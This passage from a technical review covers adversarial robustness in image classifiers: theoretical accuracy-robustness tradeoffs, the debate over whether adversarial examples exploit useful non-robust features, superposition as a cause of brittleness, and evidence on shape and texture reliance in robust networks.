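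A curved boundary, such as a neural network can learn, does no better here than a straight one. If a classifier mislabels some region, an attacker with budget ε can also cause errors on every input within ε of that region. Among regions of equal probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when extended by ε in every direction. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to show that for every classifier there is a linear one with no more clean errors and no more errors under attack. The tradeoff therefore applies to every classifier, however much data or computation is used to train it.

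With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. Suppose the classes are centred at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The Bayes-optimal classifier assigns the middle label to inputs between about −0.35 and 0.35. An attacker who can shift an input by up to 0.45 can push any input out of this interval, and can push inputs on either side into it. The most robust classifier therefore never predicts the middle label, which lowers clean accuracy from 60.2% to 58.9% but raises robust accuracy from 40.7% to 49.6%.

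### Why the norm matters

Whether balanced classes avoid the tradeoff, as the ℓ2 results might suggest, depends on how one measures the perturbation. With a budget of 0.06, an ℓ2 attacker who changes 10,000 features equally can change each by only 0.0006, while an ℓ∞ attacker can change each by 0.06.

Dobriban and colleagues found the most robust linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks. The Bayes-optimal weight for each feature is its mean μᵢ. The robust classifier shrinks each weight towards zero by the attack budget ε and drops any feature whose mean is within ε of zero.

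In a version of the earlier example, every feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One feature has mean 1.5y, 10,000 others have mean 0.03y, and the labels are equally common. The Bayes-optimal classifier reaches 99.96% clean accuracy but only 2.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature and reaches 93.3% clean accuracy and 92.5% robust accuracy. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the Bayes-optimal classifier would also be the most robust.

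The restriction to linear classifiers matters little for balanced classes, because earlier work cited by Dobriban and colleagues proved that the most robust classifier is then linear. The conflict arises only if the features differ in strength. If every mean were equally large and above ε, subtracting ε would leave all the weights equal, and with balanced classes the classifier would not change.

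### Predicting a number instead of a label

A similar conflict appears in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) assumes that the correct output is a weighted sum of normally distributed features plus random noise, and measures performance by average squared error.

An ℓ2 attacker can shift a linear prediction by at most ε times the length of its weight vector. Smaller weights reduce this shift, but moving the weights away from their true values makes clean predictions worse. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every best compromise is the true weight vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

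One of their examples uses a budget of 0.5 and makes the noise as large as the part of the output that the features determine. With a noise variance of 1, the true weights give a clean error of 1.00 and an error under attack of 2.05. Shrinking the weights to 90% of their true size raises the clean error by 1% but lowers the error under attack by about 6%. The lowest possible error under attack is 1.76, which requires shrinking the weights to about 52% of their true size and raises the clean error to 1.23.

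Javanmard and colleagues also showed that adversarial training can reach every one of these compromises as the amount of data per parameter grows without limit, if one chooses the training budget correctly. A better training method therefore couldn't improve on them. (With little data, adversarial training can instead lower the clean error.)

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The simplified model uses examples in its input to learn to separate normal distributions. The paper reports a tradeoff here too, although adversarial training brings the robust error close to the lowest possible value.

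### The cost for small budgets

These theorems prove that a conflict can exist, but its size depends heavily on the budget. In the first example, reducing the ℓ∞ budget from 0.06 to 0.01 raises the robust accuracy of the weak-feature average from 0.13% to 97.7%. That is higher than the strong feature's 95%, so there is no longer a reason to discard the weak features.

In the example with a rare class, the loss of clean accuracy also shrinks quickly as the perturbation budget ε decreases. The most robust threshold lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points when ε is 0.5, but by only about 0.01 points when ε is 0.05. This is because the threshold moves roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small, and clean accuracy barely changes near its maximum. The CIFAR-10 measurements of Tsipras and colleagues fit this pattern only in part, since the loss nearly vanished at their smallest ℓ2 budget but not at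 their smallest ℓ∞ budget.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more general limit for two-class problems, without assuming normal distributions or restricting the classifier's shape. They measured accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the robust classifier and the Bayes-optimal one, which is roughly the farthest that any part of one boundary lies from the other. This distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes-optimal classifier is regular enough, and at most of order √ε otherwise, so the most robust classifier approaches the most accurate one as the budget ε shrinks.

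This result makes the conflict look less severe for flexible classifiers, but it doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. It bounds the distance between the boundaries, not the number of extra errors, since many inputs may lie in the gap. The result also applies as ε approaches zero, whereas experimenters use fixed budgets such as 8/255.

### The assumption that creates the conflict

All these conflicts arise only if no robust feature predicts the label perfectly. A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the label after any perturbation within the budget. If such a feature predicted the label perfectly, a classifier that used only that feature would have 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy.

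Tsipras and colleagues assume in their model that p is less than 1. They acknowledge that they implicitly assumed that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would classify perfectly. The average of the weak features would be just as easy to attack, but it would be unnecessary.

The normal distributions in the other classification examples overlap, so no feature can be perfect there either. But the conflict almost disappears if the centres are far apart compared with the budget. In the rare-class example with s = 5 instead of 1, the two thresholds are 0.14 and 0.15, and both classifiers make almost no errors.

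Noise has the same effect in regression, because it prevents the features from determining the output exactly. With the noise set to zero in the formula of Javanmard and colleagues, the true weights give both the lowest clean error and the lowest error under attack for any budget below about 0.8. Their example used a budget of 0.5, so it would have had no tradeoff without noise.

The assumption that no feature is perfect is necessary for a conflict but not sufficient. Two equally common classes with normal distributions have no perfect feature, yet the same classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attacker. A conflict also requires the most accurate classifier to rely on evidence that the attacker can alter to mislead it, and the most robust classifier to weigh that evidence differently.

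The theorems therefore establish that for some distributions the Bayes-optimal classifier is not robust. They don't show that photographs follow such a distribution. Javanmard and colleagues write that many natural problems clearly have a predictor with both the best clean accuracy and high robustness. Small pixel changes don't fool people, but this doesn't prove that such a predictor exists for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machines on some image benchmarks, perhaps because the machines also use brittle patterns that people ignore.

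Whether a perfect robust classifier exists for real images depends largely on how far apart the classes are. Even if one exists, standard networks might get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, as Tsipras and colleagues note. Adversarial training would then stop a network from using those features, and its clean accuracy would fall unless it learned robust features to replace them.

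## Does high test accuracy partly rest on brittle features?

A non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) edited training images to test whether standard networks get some of their accuracy from such features. They first removed most of the non-robust features, and standard training on the resulting images produced a partly robust network. They also trained a network on images whose labels agreed only with the non-robust features. Nearly all of these images looked mislabelled, but the network still classified many ordinary test images correctly.

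### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They rescale every feature so that its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

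The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a higher average means that the feature predicts the label better. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The formula therefore gives the same average when the attacker does the most damage to the feature on every input. A useful, non-robust feature has an average that is clearly positive on unaltered inputs and negative under attack.

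The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and brittle features. Its strong feature is right 95% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.90, which an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 lowers only to 0.84. The rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which the same attack lowers to −0.95.

A feature can be both useful and brittle when the classes lie close together but each varies little. Suppose a feature (before rescaling) is centred on 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.03. It separates the classes almost perfectly, yet a shift of 0.2 moves a typical member of one class to the centre of the other. If the centres were at ±1 and the standard deviation was 1, the feature would be right only 84% of the time, but the same shift would have little effect. For two normal distributions, Ilyas and colleagues proved that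 training against an ℓ2 attacker produces a classifier that treats every direction as more variable than it is, which most reduces its reliance on the directions that vary least.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the brittle ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter the features in CIFAR-10 images. They assumed that such a network relies mostly on robust features.

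1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. They passed each training image through this network and recorded the outputs of the layer just before the final one. The network's last step is a linear classifier that uses only these numbers.
3. They picked another training image at random, ignoring its label, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network gave nearly the same numbers for it.
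4. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.
5. They trained a new network on the adjusted images by standard training and tested it on the ordinary test set.

The random starting image is meant to make the other features useless. If the robust network ignores a pattern, the adjustment should leave that pattern roughly as it was in the starting image, whose class is unrelated to the new label. This is an assumption, since the adjustment might also change such patterns.

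As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
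| Standard, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on images rebuilt using the robust network raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. In the control, rebuilding alone didn't have this effect. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the images don't merely encode the parameters of the network that produced them.

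The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At the 0.25 budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on unseen rebuilt images, and 48% on ordinary test images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested robustness with PGD, using up to 2,500 steps, and with one other attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and concluded that the supposedly robust features are not robust. That conclusion is stronger than its figures support. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the original 21.85%, though it was only 8.2% without the usual random flips and crops. Against an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, which the source network had not been trained to resist,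 it was 12.4%. Standard training on the rebuilt images therefore gives some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does, and it transfers poorly to another norm.

### Training on apparently mislabelled images

The rebuilt images show that removing features can make a network more robust, but they don't show that non-robust features help a network classify ordinary pictures. To test that, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which non-robust features were the main guide to the right answer.

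1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original images by standard training.
2. They chose a target class for each training image.
3. They used PGD to find a perturbation, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made the network classify the image as the target.
4. They relabelled the perturbed image as the target class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "frog", although it still looked like the same dog.
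5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, each image had a random target class. In the other, the target was the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat was labeled "deer".

They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose categories they merged into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. They used an ℓ2 budget of 3 for Restricted ImageNet because its images are larger.

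| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer, separately collected test set, scoring 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories in Restricted ImageNet, so unless the researchers balanced the test set, the scores on it depend mostly on whether the network recognises dogs.

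The new network's success on real pictures suggests that PGD changes patterns that also predict the label in unaltered photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned those quirks and failed on real pictures. This would help explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed for one network also fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on the ordinary test set.

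### Why fixed targets are the stricter test

Random targets don't rule out a contribution from robust features, because a perturbation can slightly change those too. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to the experiment's critics, gives the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust because no such shift changes its sign.

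With random targets, half the cats and half the dogs get the label "cat", and the rest get the label "dog". The attack raises the feature by 0.1 on every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image labelled "dog". Images labelled "cat" now have values of 1.1 (for cats) or −0.9 (for dogs), which average 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network that learns this weak correlation would treat positive values as "cat" and so classify every unaltered image correctly using a robust feature.

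With fixed targets, every cat is labeled "dog" and has a value of 0.9, while every dog is labeled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would learn that positive values mean "dog" and get every unaltered picture wrong. Robust features can therefore only lower the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so any success must come from features the attack reversed.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much the loophole matters on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could calculate exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set with random targets and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with fixed targets.

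Some of the 63.3% for random targets may therefore come from robust features. (Goh compared his 23.5% with 88%, but 88% is the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) He called his estimate a weak lower bound, because a deep network could pick up robust features that a linear one misses. With fixed targets, he found no such leakage and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of their main reasons for using fixed targets.

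A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeated the experiment but attacked an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change under small perturbations. The perturbed images then had few non-robust features that matched their new labels. With random targets, the new network's clean accuracy was 25.2%, close to what Goh obtained from robust features alone. With fixed targets, it was 5.8%, and the new network had mostly learned the shifted labels, giving the next class in the list for 65.5% of test pictures. When they attacked a standard network instead, the new network gave the next class for only 16.2% and the correct class for 43.7%.

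### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, including Goh's. Another, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network without containing anything useful to another. He used ten extra networks with the same architecture as the target network f but different random starting parameters. For an image with correct label y and target class t, his attack minimises

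$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label, which discourages any change that would also push them towards the target. Both this attack and ordinary PGD fooled f at least 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with each attack.

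| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His adversarial examples hardly ever fooled a new network, and a new network trained on them learned the shifted labels that a person would expect from the pictures. He concluded that PGD finds useful features, but that perturbations exploiting only one network's flaws are also common.

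Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing flaws such as overfitting would therefore not be enough to make networks robust. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the examples without useful features are the ones that don't transfer.

Their reply is convincing on both points, but they also argued that networks trained on fixed-target images learn the non-robust association better than the robust one. This is true in their own CIFAR-10 experiment (43.7% to 16.2%), whereas in Nakkiran's PGD run with the ℓ∞ norm, the network learned the robust association better (40.4% to 23.7%). Which association a network learns better therefore depends on the attack and the training setup.

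Nakkiran also gave an example in which vulnerability comes only from overfitting. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became brittle as it fitted the wrong labels. This brittleness did not improve clean accuracy, so a network's vulnerability to attack does not measure how much it gains from non-robust features.

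The fixed-target result also implies a way to sabotage training. Nakkiran points out that if an attacker perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps the correct labels, the network should learn shifted labels. By the original CIFAR-10 figures, it would label 43.7% of ordinary test pictures as the class before the correct one, such as "bird" for a cat, even though every training image looked normal and had the right label.

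### Is the information only leaking from the first network?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network succeeds because the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another from its outputs, and Wallace showed that this can happen with wrong labels and no perturbations.

He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels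 classified 91% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their experiment is a kind of distillation, but said that it distills features. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse in a field a frog. A new network trained on that mistake can learn the same association, which helps on real pictures because frogs often do appear against green. Similarly, a network can learn from adversarial perturbations only if they contain patterns that predict the label in real pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to Nakkiran's images. The labels on these images match the first network's predictions, just as the labels on PGD's images do, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing useful.

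Wallace's experiments make the original result less surprising, since good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself show that non-robust features are responsible. But his mislabelled images may have shared visible features with the classes they were mistaken for. In the fixed-target experiment, the visible features consistently favour the wrong answer, and the information from the first network must be in the perturbation. Distillation explains how that information reaches the new network, and the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures shows that the information is useful for classifying them.

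### A flaw in the definition

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is looser than the idea behind it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that one can create such a feature by mixing a useful robust feature with useless noise. For a linear feature, which multiplies each pixel by a weight in the vector a and adds up the results, usefulness under attack is

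$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The subtracted term is the largest shift an attacker can cause, ε‖a‖\*, divided by the feature's natural spread, ‖a‖Σ. For an ℓ∞ attacker, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even if its brittle part contains no information about the label. The strong feature in the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.90. If we add 10,000 features of pure noise, their rescaled average predicts nothing, but an ℓ∞ attack of 0.06 can shift it by six standard deviations. An equal mixture of the strong feature and this average has a usefulness of 0.64, which falls to about −3.6 under attack.

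Nakkiran made a broader objection to the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature, one can define another that matches it on all inputs that ever occur but changes sharply at nearby inputs. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so their presence doesn't distinguish one dataset from another.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that a more precise definition was needed, but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules out mixtures like Goh's. If the features were such mixtures, the attack would reverse only the noise, the robust part would point to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary pictures. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on them, so at least some of the reversed patterns must themselves predict the label. This makes the experiment better evidence than the definition, and Goh agreed that it separates the two cases.

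### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled images. They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

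They created a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 by rebuilding images much as in the 2019 experiment, except that each non-robust image had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from its random starting image. They trained each kind of network on each version, then used the labels to train a linear classifier on the network's outputs. Relative usefulness is this classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, divided by the accuracy it reaches when the whole procedure uses the original images.

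On CIFAR-10, relative usefulness was at least 0.79 for all four methods with robust images, but fell as low as 0.31 with non-robust images. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. There, non-robust images scored 0.65 in supervised learning but only 0.14 for the diffusion model, while robust images scored 0.88 and 0.86. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network were equally specialised. On CIFAR-10, they gave 60.0% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them and 18.7% in supervised learning.

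Attacks also transferred poorly between learning methods. Perturbations computed for a supervised ResNet-50 fooled supervised networks of other designs, but not a contrastive network with the same architecture. In another test, attacking the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacking the classification loss of a supervised network cut accuracy to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method and are not truly useful.

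That conclusion depends on a new meaning of "useful". Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it predicts the label, which is what matters for clean accuracy. Li and colleagues require a useful feature to work under every learning method.

Their experiment also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each non-robust image looks like a random photograph, and only its faint perturbation matches the label. A network trained without labels is likely to represent the visible picture much more than the perturbation. The linear classifier would then score badly even if the network had learned excellent visual features, because the labels are unrelated to the visible picture. The low scores show that these methods learn little about non-robust features, not that those features fail to predict labels in real photographs.

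The results are evidence against the view that non-robust features are a property of the data that any learner would pick up. Engstrom and colleagues had already said in 2019 that they did not hold this view, and that perhaps only some architectures can learn such features. Li and colleagues show that the training objective matters at least as much as the architecture.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of brittleness in how a network stores its features. They use "feature" to mean a direction in the network's internal activations that represents some property of the input. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly,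 which is called superposition.

The overlap causes interference. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, then feature j appears to be active by

$$a_i\,\langle \vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how much two directions overlap. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference is small and the network can filter it out with a threshold. An attacker can make it add up. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them at a strength of 0.2 adds 0.02 per feature, or 1.0 in total. The target then looks fully present although nothing in the picture resembles it. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

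Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a small artificial network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present. Rarer features led the network to store more features per dimension, so they could control superposition and test its effect on robustness. They measured vulnerability by the reconstruction error after an ℓ2 perturbation of 10% of the average input's length.

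Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. With an older attack designed for this kind of network, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the networks compared in detail, average interference was twice as high without this training. Some networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so how the features overlap seems to matter too.

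The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. On each model's activations they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct the activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstruction error was lower for the more robust models, which the researchers interpret as less superposition. PGD also activated more features than clean images did, with 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers. In the first layer the difference was only 40 compared with 36. (An earlier version of the chart exaggerated these differences because of a plotting error, which they corrected in September 2025.)

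The account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests a second reason why robust models would be easier to reconstruct, though Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, it has fewer features left to represent, and an autoencoder should reconstruct its activations more easily whatever the cause of the brittleness. The ResNet-18 results therefore fit both accounts. The artificial network gives stronger evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but it reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting labels, so it can't show how much superposition contributes to a classifier's accuracy.

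The two accounts are also more compatible than their titles suggest. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image result by saying that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on real pictures. On this view, a network learns something useful from the perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues found, but the features need not be brittle in themselves, and they are easy to manipulate because the network stores them so tightly together.

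If the useful patterns are themselves brittle, a robust network loses accuracy because it has to do without them. If superposition is the cause, a robust network could keep the same patterns but would need more room to store them, so it loses accuracy because it can represent fewer features. Gorton and Lewis call this tradeoff unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, but they acknowledge that they can't say how much it contributes in real networks.

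### How much accuracy depends on non-robust features?

In the fixed-target experiment, a network that had to rely on non-robust features reached 43.7% accuracy. This doesn't mean that an ordinary network gets 43.7% of its accuracy from such features, because it can use robust features on the same pictures.

A robust network also correctly labeled at least three-quarters of the pictures that the fixed-target network got right. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 90.8% of the test pictures correctly, and the fixed-target network classified 43.7% correctly. These figures add up to 134.5%, so both networks must have been right on at least 34.5% of the pictures.

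Another estimate of the share of accuracy that requires non-robust features is the 4.4-point difference in clean accuracy between the standard and the robust network. This could be too low because the robust network still uses some brittle patterns, as shown by the drop in its accuracy from 90.8% to 70.9% under an attack at its own training budget. It could also be too high, because adversarial training may fail to find robust features that would have correctly classified the pictures the robust network gets wrong.

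The experiments also do not prove that high accuracy requires non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example with two features in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training does not find it, because the brittle feature also predicts the label and using both features lowers the loss further. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier and loses no accuracy. The CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet results show that non-robust features can be enough for substantial test accuracy. But a standard network might use them on photographs because they lower the loss further, as in this example, even where robust features alone would give equal accuracy.

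## What do robustly trained models rely on instead?

If adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, the accuracy it keeps must come from other patterns. Researchers look for these by computing which changes to an image affect the network most, or by removing one kind of information and measuring how much accuracy drops. Robust networks depend more than standard ones on edges and outlines, and the features they learn often work better on new tasks. But some also depend more on an object's background, and robust networks' outputs for many images still differ from people's judgments.

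### Input gradients and large perturbations

The gradient that PGD follows can be drawn as a picture highlighting the pixels that affect the prediction most. Tsipras and colleagues drew these pictures for standard and robust networks, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image and saw the same contrast. Both comparisons rely on judging example pictures by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues call theirs exploratory. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to one image.

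Tsipras and colleagues therefore also tested large changes, running PGD from a test image with a much larger budget than the one used in training. Attacking a standard network produced what looked like the original image with noise added, but attacking a robust network gave the image visible features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class. Blending this result with the original gave a smooth, plausible series of images between the two classes. This suggests that PGD has to alter something a person can see to change a robust network's prediction. It also makes it less likely that these networks resist attacks merely by obfuscating their gradients, since following the gradients produces recognizable features.

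### Images with the same representation

A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers from the layer just before the final one. Ilyas and colleagues built their robust training set by matching these representations. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure to compare networks. They started with one photograph, x₁, and changed it to match the representation of an unrelated photograph, x₂.

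With a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like x₁, although its representation was nearly the same as that of x₂. With a robust ResNet-50, it looked like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class that was absent from the training data.

Adversarial training directly enforces only that small changes to an image have small effects, but it also changed how the robust network responded to larger changes. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from x₁, they couldn't closely match the network's representation of x₂ until the limit was far above the training budget.

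They also searched for images that made a single number in the representation as large as possible. For robust networks, the search produced recognisable patterns that stayed the same whatever the starting image. For standard networks, it mostly produced patterns that were meaningless to people.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but standard ImageNet networks classify it as an elephant. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the same test on standard and adversarially trained versions of three architectures, using an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the adversarial training. When a network's prediction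 matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 25% of the time for standard networks and about 67% for robust ones.

Zhang and Zhu instead removed most of the texture from ordinary test pictures by repainting each one in a different style, which kept the outlines. They scored each ResNet-18 only on pictures whose original version it had classified correctly. This could favour less accurate networks, because the pictures they get right may be easier. As a control, they trained a standard network that underfitted the data and so had low clean accuracy without being robust.

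| Training | Clean accuracy, Caltech-256 | Accuracy under PGD, Caltech-256 | Repainted Caltech-256 | Repainted Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 0% | 16.83% | 7.25% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.04% | 0% | 9.75% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.11% | 1.70% | 22.07% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.41% | 31.16% | 19.75% | 18.81% |

The adversarially trained networks did better than both standard ones, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. But the network trained at 1/255 did about as well on repainted pictures as the one trained at 8/255, even though it had almost no robustness and had lost only 4.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 16.9 for the other. So relying less on texture explains little of the robustness gained at larger budgets, and probably little of the accuracy lost.

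Chen and colleagues removed other kinds of information from pictures that both versions of an architecture had classified correctly. The standard ResNet-50 classified 4.0% of black silhouettes correctly, and the robust one 22.3%. When they cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape, the standard network did better, with 58.0% correct against 34.5%. The other two architectures showed the same pattern on both tests. But relying on shape didn't make the robust networks resistant to distortion in general. Two of the three did worse than their standard versions on pictures with added noise, blur and similar faults.

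*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults in the test with conflicting shape and texture. The textures also contain pieces of outline, they fill the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on icons shaped like the objects. In the paper's own test, smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid of squares, which breaks up small parts of the object, left it with only 28%. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape.

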